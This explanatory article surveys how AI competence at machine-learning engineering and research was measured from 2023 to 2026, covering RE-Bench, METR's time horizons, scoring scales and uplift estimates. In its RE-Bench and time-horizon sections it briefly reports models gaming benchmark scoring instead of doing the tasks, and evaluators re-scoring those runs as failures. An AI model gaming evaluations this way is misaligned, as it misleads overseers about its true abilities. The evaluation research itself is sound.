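# Measured growth of AI competence in machine-learning engineering and research, 2023 to 2026

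## What is being measured, and what gradual or sudden growth would look like

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each new model takes a lot of skilled work by people, who write and fix the training code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Language models now do part of that work. Since 2023, universities, AI companies and independent evaluators have tried to measure how large that part is and how quickly it is growing. Many of the measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

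### Engineering and research

Suppose a script that trains a small language model takes an hour to run, and an engineer is asked to make it faster without changing what it produces. The engineer finds the slow parts, rewrites them, times the result and tries again. The work succeeds if the script runs faster and its output is still correct. Before that work begins, a researcher has to decide whether a faster script is worth a week of someone's time, or whether the model is too small for anyone to learn anything from it, and timing the script can't settle that decision.

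Machine-learning engineering means building, training, debugging and speeding up models once somebody has set the goal. Machine-learning research means choosing the questions, designing and running the experiments, and judging the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws nearly the same line, with code, infrastructure and supervising training runs on one side, and choosing experiments and interpreting their results on the other. The boundary is blurred because engineering requires judgement well before anyone would call the work research. Anthropic, for example, describes how its staff progress: a newcomer repairs a broken export button, a more experienced colleague finds out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build.

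In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI development into generating ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They observe that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect the generation and ranking of ideas. Benchmarks favour engineering because a computer can check whether code runs faster but not whether a research question was worth asking. A high score therefore may not show that a model can come up with good research ideas. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

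### How a test works

A language model by itself only produces text. To work on the training script, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools to open files and run commands, manages its memory and organises its attempts. An agent is a language model that uses such tools in a loop to pursue a task over many actions.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early METR report, describes the loop step by step. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes some reasoning and then one action, such as a terminal command. The scaffold executes the action, adds it and its output to the text the model sees, and asks for the next one. Some scaffolds also let the model hand parts of the job to fresh copies of itself. In Kinniment and colleagues' experience, the quality of the scaffold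 made a significant difference to what an agent could do. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and it can rise when only the scaffold has improved.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Its scores mean little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of skilled people on the same tasks. *MLE-bench*, for instance, consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. Its baseline comes from the public leaderboards, which show whether an agent's entry would have won a medal against the human entrants.

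One of two common problems with benchmarks is saturation, which happens when models score so high that the test no longer separates them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. The scores flattened at the end because of the exam, not because AI progress slowed.

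The other is leakage, when test material or solutions reach a model or agent and inflate its score, often because they were online when the developer collected its training data. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) asked a GPT-4 agent to build good models for a range of datasets. It succeeded almost 90% of the time on well-known older datasets, as little as 10% on Kaggle challenges launched after GPT-4 was trained, and never on BabyLM, a newer research challenge. *MLAgentBench* (2024), their expanded version of the test, included newer models and found a wider spread, from 100% to 0%. Leakage is a natural explanation, but the older datasets may also be easier, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

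### Three shapes of growth

Suppose a benchmark is scored from 0 to 100, and someone records the best score by any model every six months. Here are three invented series.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual growth | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Step | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Bend | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Gradual growth is improvement at a roughly constant rate on a stated scale, here ten points every half-year. A step is a one-off gain well above the earlier trend, after which the old rate resumes. The second series gains thirty points at the fourth reading, then ten at each reading after that. A bend is a lasting change in the rate of improvement. In the third series, the gains double at the fourth reading and stay doubled.

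At the fourth reading, nobody could tell the step (a one-time jump) from the bend (a lasting increase in the growth rate), because both series have just risen above their trend. Only later readings show whether the faster growth lasts. Recent data always has this problem, because the newest and most impressive result has no later readings to compare it with.

Real series can also combine the shapes. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four series and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. On three of the four, a pair of straight lines did best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, so the change was both a step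 and a bend. On the fourth series, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI also had to account for how often companies release models, because more frequent releases break records more often and can make progress look faster when only the release schedule has changed.

### What the choice of scale does

An invented series, again measured every six months, gives the length of task an agent can complete, in minutes of human work: 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128. On an ordinary axis, the line rises slowly and then steeply, and the last gain, 64 minutes, equals the full task length reached six months earlier. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the same numbers form a straight line because the length doubles every six months. The same progress can therefore look like a sudden take-off or gradual growth, depending on the axis.

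The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives a real case in which the choice of scale changes how sudden growth looks. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent should complete half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. On a linear scale, that increase was larger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly six between GPT-4, which the essay puts at four minutes, and Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

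Equal distances on a logarithmic scale need not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them thirty were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If successive models improved in ability at an even rate, their time horizons would rise quickly between two and thirty minutes, and the growth would look sudden.

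Scoring rules can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has ten parts and an agent earns credit only if it gets all ten right. If its chance of success on each part is *p*, independent of the others, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises evenly from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the pass rate rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Someone who saw only the pass rate would record two results near zero and then a sharp rise.

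A surge on one test alone is weak evidence of a surge in ability. The evidence is stronger when the surge also appears on tests with different tasks and scoring, and when it remains after the results are expressed on a different scale.

### Why the shape matters

AI systems that can do research on their own could speed up the development of their successors. Chan and colleagues point out that this would bring forward both the benefits of AI and its destructive uses, and that laws and institutions may not adapt any faster than they do now. If the ability grows along a smooth trend, people can extend the trend to estimate when it will arrive, and prepare. If the trend bends upward, the ability will arrive earlier than estimated, though new measurements will show the error. If the ability arrives in a sudden step, where one generation of models cannot run a research project and the next one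 can, there may be no warning.

The agents METR tested in 2023 were plainly weak, but Kinniment and colleagues declined to conclude that the next generation would be weak too, because they knew of no evidence that scores on their kind of test rise continuously as models grow. Close observation doesn't guarantee a timely warning either. Anthropic watches for automated research under its safety policy and published a risk report in August 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

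### Ability, uplift and overall pace

Different kinds of evidence measure different things. Autonomous tests, in which an agent works alone on a set task, measure ability. They are cheap to repeat, but real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback, so a rising score can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is. Trials that compare people working with and without AI measure how it affects their work. These trials cost much more to run, and Chan and colleagues warn that the participants differ from one trial to the next, which makes a trend hard to read. Company records, such as the share of code written by AI or staff survey responses, measure use. They come closest to the real work, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the most informative data stay inside the companies, and that much of what the public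 hears is self-reported by people with a reason to stress AI's contribution.

Ability also differs from uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a person produces in a given time. An agent may write a correct program in minutes and still save its user little time, if checking the program takes as long as writing it would have. An uplift figure can also be read in more than one way. Anthropic reported that one of its models made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested one straightforward reading, that the model helps the company as much as if its technical employees could fit four hours of work into every hour, which is a far stronger claim than that they produce four times as much code.

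Uplift differs in turn from the overall pace of progress, the speed at which a developer's models improve. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that makes them faster does not by itself give them more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress here means improvement from better methods. With compute fixed, doubling the effective labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. To double progress, labour has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), about 3.5. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a larger speed-up of labour, because better models also come from larger training runs. She puts it at four- to ninefold at first,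 and perhaps tenfold later, as researchers use up the easier ideas. The exponents in such models are assumptions, so the exact multiples deserve little trust. It is more certain that a given uplift produces a smaller change in pace where compute is a bottleneck. METR (2026), in a July note on researcher uplift at Anthropic, found that an uplift above twofold for researchers was consistent with an effect on the company's research and development as a whole that Anthropic put "well short of" twofold.

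### The starting point in 2023

In 2023 agents could do very little of this work. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks. Two were plain machine-learning engineering. One was to install GPT-J, a freely available language model, on a rented server, and the other was to retrain another such model, LLaMA-7B, to handle longer texts. No agent completed either task. In the best attempt at the first, the agent rented a large server and copied the code it needed onto it, but got no further. On the second, one agent wrongly concluded that it could not create a login key, one got stuck in a loop while browsing the web, one kept repeating commands that had already failed, and one gave up after setbacks. The agents often made sensible plans and carried out many single steps correctly, but they failed when something went wrong and they had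 to work out why.

Models did no better at ordinary software repair. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 real problems from twelve public code projects and tested whether models could fix them. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% (about 45 problems). *When AI builds itself* reports that in the years of the early chatbots, Anthropic staff had them write short pieces of code and copied the output into a text editor by hand.

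## RE-Bench: agents and human experts on the same research-engineering tasks

Only two of the twelve tasks that Kinniment and colleagues set in 2023 were plain machine-learning engineering. Huang and colleagues built MLAgentBench, the first suite devoted to such work, in the same year. Its final version has 13 tasks, each with a dataset and starter code. In one, the agent improves a program that sorts CIFAR-10, an old collection of small photographs, into ten classes. In another, BabyLM, it trains a language model on roughly as much text as a child hears.

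The agents could read and write files, run code and look at the output. A run succeeded if it beat the starter code by at least 10%. Huang and colleagues' best agent ran on Claude 3 Opus and succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, but success rates varied widely between older datasets and recent Kaggle challenges. The agents planned badly over many steps and sometimes hallucinated, stating things that weren't true.

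MLAgentBench is now mainly of historical interest. The models it tested are long out of date, and the suite has no human baseline. A 10% gain over the starter code might take a professional ten minutes or a week, so a success rate of 37.5% can't be compared with a person's work.

### Seven tasks and 61 experts

In RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), published by Wijk and colleagues in November 2024, METR gave people and agents the same seven tasks under the same conditions. Each task is meant to occupy an expert for about eight hours.

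| Task | The job | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) without changing the result | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast program for a graphics processor that computes running totals over a huge list | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers, are in the wrong order | How well the model predicts text |
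| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, without division, exponentials and other standard operations | How well the model predicts the words |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best design for a much larger one | How good the prediction is |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a useful chatbot | How often another model prefers its answers |
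| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Build a scaffold that gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in the language Rust | Share of problems solved |

Most of the work in RE-Bench is engineering, because METR has already set the goal and a computer can measure the result. The scaling-law task comes closest to research. The agent has to choose which small experiments to run, decide what they imply and commit to a prediction without seeing its score.

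The raw results come in different units, so Wijk and colleagues converted them to a common scale:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The starting code given to everyone scores 0, and a strong reference solution, written in advance by a person, scores 1. Scores can exceed 1. For the LLM Foundry task, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the script takes 300 seconds at the start and 94 seconds in the reference solution, and that the model cut this to 47. In plain seconds, that would be a score of 253/206, or about 1.23. But RE-Bench uses the logarithm of the running time, so that each halving counts equally, which gives a score of about 1.60. Google DeepMind described the result as double the human baseline, which is true of the speed but not of the score.

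Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting code in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution, which scores 1, in 24%. The tasks were therefore feasible in a working day but hard enough to separate good attempts from weak ones, and a score of 1 was well above what a typical expert achieved.

### Best-of-k sampling

Agents are cheap to run repeatedly, and their results vary a lot from one run to the next. Wijk and colleagues therefore compared people and agents by total working time. An agent with eight hours can do one eight-hour run, four two-hour runs or sixteen half-hour runs, and only the best run counts. This method is called best-of-k, where *k* is the number of runs.

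A hypothetical agent works for half an hour at a time and scores 0 in 70% of its runs, 0.4 in 20% and 1.0 in 10%, for an average of 0.18. The chance that at least one of *k* runs scores 0.4 or more is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, and the chance that at least one scores 1.0 is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. The expected best score is therefore 0.4 × (1 − 0.7ᵏ) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ).

| Total time | Runs (*k*) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
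| 30 minutes | 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 0.51 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 0.89 |
| 32 hours | 64 | 1.00 |

The score rises from the first row to the last because the agent has more chances at a lucky run, not because it is more capable. The gains also shrink. Going from two hours to eight adds 0.38, while going from eight to 32 adds only 0.11. This agent can't score above 1.0 however many runs it gets, because no single run scores higher than that.

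Best-of-k also requires a way to pick the best run. The agent can check its own score on most RE-Bench tasks, but not on the scaling-law task. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) therefore uses the average of all runs for that task instead of the best one. Ordinary research often has no score to check, so somebody would have to read and judge all sixteen attempts.

### Why people overtook agents as time budgets grew

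The best agents of late 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours, which for the experts meant the best of several eight-hour attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

An expert new to the code spends much of the first two hours reading it, getting it to run and working out what makes the task hard, and may have little to show at the end of that time. The agents needed almost no time to read the code, already knew many of the standard techniques, and wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. On the kernel task, one agent wrote a faster GPU program than any expert did.

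After that, the experts, who had started with lower scores, gained more from each extra hour and kept improving while the agents' scores levelled off. A person who learns at hour three that an approach is hopeless can use that knowledge at hour four. Separate agent runs all start from the same code, so extra time mostly added more samples from the same distribution, as in the table above. Longer runs didn't fix this, because the agents tended to keep working from a wrong assumption even when their own results contradicted it.

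In 2024, whether agents matched experts at research engineering depended on the time budget. The budget counts total hours of work, and agents can split those hours across parallel runs. Sixteen two-hour runs use 32 hours of budget but finish in two hours if there are enough machines.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

METR continued to use RE-Bench in the larger set of tasks from which it calculates time horizons, where it scores each run separately as a pass or a fail. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set the pass mark at the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. They noted that the models of the time were below human level on these tasks, so their partial progress usually counted as failure.

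METR publishes its run logs, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* tabulates the share of passes for each model. Here are some of them, in order of release:

| Model | Released | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 19% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38% |
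| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 25% |

If METR kept the same pass mark for the later models, agents overtook the eight-hour human result between November 2025 and February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to pass in more than half of its runs, at 62%. That figure would match 28 passes in 45 runs, and with so few runs the true rate could be slightly under half. Opus 4.6 passed in 97% of its runs, something like 38 of 39, which leaves much less doubt. The pass mark is an average of human scores, so many expert attempts also fall below it, and an agent that almost always clears it is doing better than the typical expert.

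The limits on agents and human experts aren't quite the same, however. METR limits its agents by tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found that the model's performance improved only modestly beyond five million.

Google's own tests provide a second series of scores, using a different method. Google leaves out the GPT-2 and Rust tasks, which need internet access. For each of the other five, it estimates a model's best score in 16 two-hour runs by repeatedly sampling 16 runs from a pool of 24. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the LLM Foundry and scaling-law tasks and about the same on the other three. Google DeepMind later reported an average score of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and, in February 2026, 1.27 for Gemini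 3.1 Pro.

An average above 1 is better than the human reference solutions, but these scores come from 32 hours of work, so they should be compared with the scores of people who also have 32 hours. They are not direct evidence about the eight-hour result. In METR's logs, where each run counts separately, Gemini 3 Pro passed only 35% of the time. This is consistent with a high best-of-16 score, because a model can fail most of its runs and still do well on its best one. If every run had an independent 35% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in sixteen would be 1 − 0.65¹⁶, or 99.9%. The real figure would be lower, because some tasks are much harder for the model than others.

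Growth in the pass rate looks sudden. The record rose from 9% to 19% in the six months to April 2025, more than doubled again by July, and then rose from 45% to 97% between September and February. Some of this suddenness probably comes from the pass mark, since a small improvement can lift many runs from just below it to just above it.

The last part of the rise also comes from one company's models, while OpenAI's fell from 38% with GPT-5 to 25% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Cheating may explain part of the difference. When a model clearly games the scoring instead of doing the task, METR changes the result to a failure, so a model that often cheats can have a low pass rate even if it could have done the work honestly.

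At 97%, METR's pass rate has almost no room to rise, so it can't show whether Opus 4.6 was a one-time jump or part of a change in the rate of progress. Google's scale has no ceiling and could in principle keep measuring progress, but two scores three months apart are weak evidence of a trend. Google DeepMind also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation on each answer, and doesn't say whether it did the same for Gemini 3 Pro. With only five tasks, one score going from 1 to 2 would raise the average by 0.2, nearly all of the gain from 1.04 to 1.27.

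### Objections and METR's replies

RE-Bench has only seven tasks, and a model that is good at speeding up code has an advantage on two of them. The number is small because each task needed human data. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks but no human baseline, according to a comparison of agent tests in *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark for building engineering. METR has pooled RE-Bench with other tasks so that its conclusions don't rest on seven. Kwa and colleagues combined it with 163 others, which take people from a second to about 30 hours. Pooling helps with estimates of general ability, but it doesn't make the RE-Bench scores themselves any more representative of machine-learning work.

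RE-Bench has been public since 2024, and leakage into training data is a growing worry. METR keeps its solutions in password-protected files and asks users not to publish them, according to Ecosyste.ms' *RE-Bench*, a catalogue entry for the project's code. But Wijk and colleagues released the transcripts of their agents' attempts, and the task instructions are openly available. The training data of later models may include either, which could have raised their scores. This matters most for the 2026 results, which are also the most striking.

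Another objection is that nobody in the RE-Bench experiment had context, by which Kwa and colleagues mean what experienced employees know about their work that isn't in the task description. The experts were new to the code, while an engineer at an AI company may have worked on the same code for years. METR tested how much this matters on a small set of real problems from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. An agent that matches eight hours of an outsider's work may therefore match only an hour or two of an insider's.

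RE-Bench tasks are also unusually tidy. Each has a clear goal and a single numerical score, which the agent can check at any time on most tasks. A researcher may wait days for a training run and still not know whether the idea was good. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks, including RE-Bench, for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others in real time. They found an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8, and estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

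On the other tasks in METR's collection, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than task length would predict. METR replies that agents have improved just as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between early 2023 and 2025. This is good evidence against the idea that progress is confined to tidy problems, but it is a weaker defence of RE-Bench, whose tasks take eight hours. It also can't cover work as messy as writing a paper, because METR had no such tasks to test.

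In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR wrote that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks, and it treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on practical ability. It noted that agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

Google uses RE-Bench similarly, reasoning that a model that scores low is unlikely to speed up AI progress much, because the tasks cover only a narrow part of what AI researchers do. A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't show that a model can do the rest of a researcher's job. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its average score of 1.27, was still below the company's alert threshold, but it did not publish the threshold. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company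 had reported impressive machine-learning results without giving the details behind them.

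## METR's time horizons: the length of task that agents can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an agent should complete half the time. Unlike the pass rate on RE-Bench, it has no ceiling, and METR can in principle extend the scale by adding longer tasks as agents improve.

### From human times to a horizon

The tasks come from RE-Bench, from a larger METR collection called HCAST, and from a set of short software tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so machine-learning engineering is only part of what the horizon measures.

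METR measures the length of a task by timing people who do it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

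For each new model, METR's staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the agent six times on every task in a separate test set. Human reviewers re-score runs in which the agent exploited the scoring.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The term log₂(h / t) is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, that term is zero and *p* is 50%. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *β* that best match the agent's passes and failures. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

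A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. For long tasks, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

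### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6

METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 10 minutes (70 minutes). Those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. Rearranging the formula gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the left side is ln 4, or 1.386. On the right, log₂(719 / 70) is 3.36. The slope *β* is therefore 1.386 / 3.36, or about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

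| Time the task takes an expert | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 480 hours | 10% |

The curve is very shallow. The last row corresponds to twelve working weeks, far longer than any task METR had, so that figure is an extrapolation.

The same slope gives a rough estimate of how much agents would have to improve for their success rate on tasks of a fixed length to rise from 10% to 90%. The log-odds are −2.197 at 10% and +2.197 at 90%, a difference of 4.394. Dividing by 0.41 gives about 10.7 doublings of the horizon, an increase of roughly 1,600 times. That would take 43 months if the horizon doubled every four months, or more than six years if it doubled every seven months. The horizon can therefore grow exponentially while the average success rate on, say, eight-hour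 tasks rises slowly.

This calculation assumes that the slope stays the same from model to model. Early results supported this assumption. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) shows that in METR's original data the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, as expected if the curve moved towards longer tasks without changing shape. Later models fit the assumption less well. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80% horizon of 55 minutes. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon 82% longer but an 80% horizon only 27% longer.

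### Individual tasks change faster than the average

A 50% success rate at the time horizon could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others. METR examined this for GPT-5, which it estimated at the time to have a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

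GPT-5's six runs all succeeded or all failed on about two-thirds of the tasks. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would agree only 2 times in 64, or about 3%.

A smooth average can therefore hide abrupt changes. If each of a hundred equally long tasks went from certain failure to certain success between one model and the next, but at different points in the sequence of models, the average success rate would still rise gradually. The GPT-5 figures cover one model at one moment, so they can't show how quickly success on a task changes, but RE-Bench gives some idea. The pass rate on its eight-hour tasks rose from 9% to 97% in sixteen months, far less than the 43 months that the average curve implies.

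*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* explores a simpler account of why success falls with task length. If an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every minute of human work in a task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this, since agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing individual ones. Under a constant risk, the 80% horizon should be log₂(1 / 0.8), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 that would be almost four hours, but METR's curve gives 70 minutes. Constant risk would also produce mostly mixed results on tasks near the horizon, but GPT-5 didn't show this pattern.

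Accumulating mistakes probably explain part of this, but tasks of equal length also differ in ways that human time doesn't measure. Models fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, and AI systems take almost no time on some jobs that take people very long. A two-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular two-hour job.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

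The table below gives the 50% horizons of selected models. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes (3 to 10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (32 to 106 minutes) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2 to 8) |
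| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's estimate: May 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its fitting procedure. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January, before the correction, which lowered that model's value slightly to 4.9 hours.

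In three years the time horizon grew from minutes to at least two working days. When Kwa and colleagues announced the method in March 2025, the best models succeeded on almost every task that took people under four minutes, but on fewer than one in ten of those that took over four hours. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a predicted success rate of about two-thirds on four-hour tasks.

### How a seven-month doubling time became four

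Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. The figure people now cite is closer to four months, because the trend is measured from later starting dates and the tasks have changed.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own software for running agents to Inspect, a public framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models.

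| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

For the 2019 row, METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not test again.

With the same tasks, starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165. Switching to the new task suite shortens it further, to 131 days (4.3 months). The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The change of software mattered less, though GPT-4o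 and o3 did significantly better under the old system.

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model itself had not changed. Doubling times therefore depend on the tasks used to measure them, and two estimates can differ by a month without any change in the pace of AI progress.

The flat range that Fithian found, where two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, also distorts the trend, because models cross it quickly. He replaced METR's assumption of a straight-line relation between task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, and his estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's did. The best models crossed the flat range during 2024, when the horizon seemed to accelerate. It grew twelvefold in the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every two and a half months.

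Growth stayed fast after models passed thirty minutes, whereas it should have fallen back to the old rate if this distortion explained all of the acceleration. In the twelve months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon again grew twelvefold, doubling every 3.3 months. Comparing two pairs of models is a crude test, but the second pair lies entirely outside the flat range, and its horizon growth was still about twice as fast as the long-run trend.

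### How far the human times can be trusted

Any error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people also affects the time horizon. METR counts only successful attempts, and people who fail have often spent longer than those who succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analyzed METR's data and accounted for the failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two experts would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

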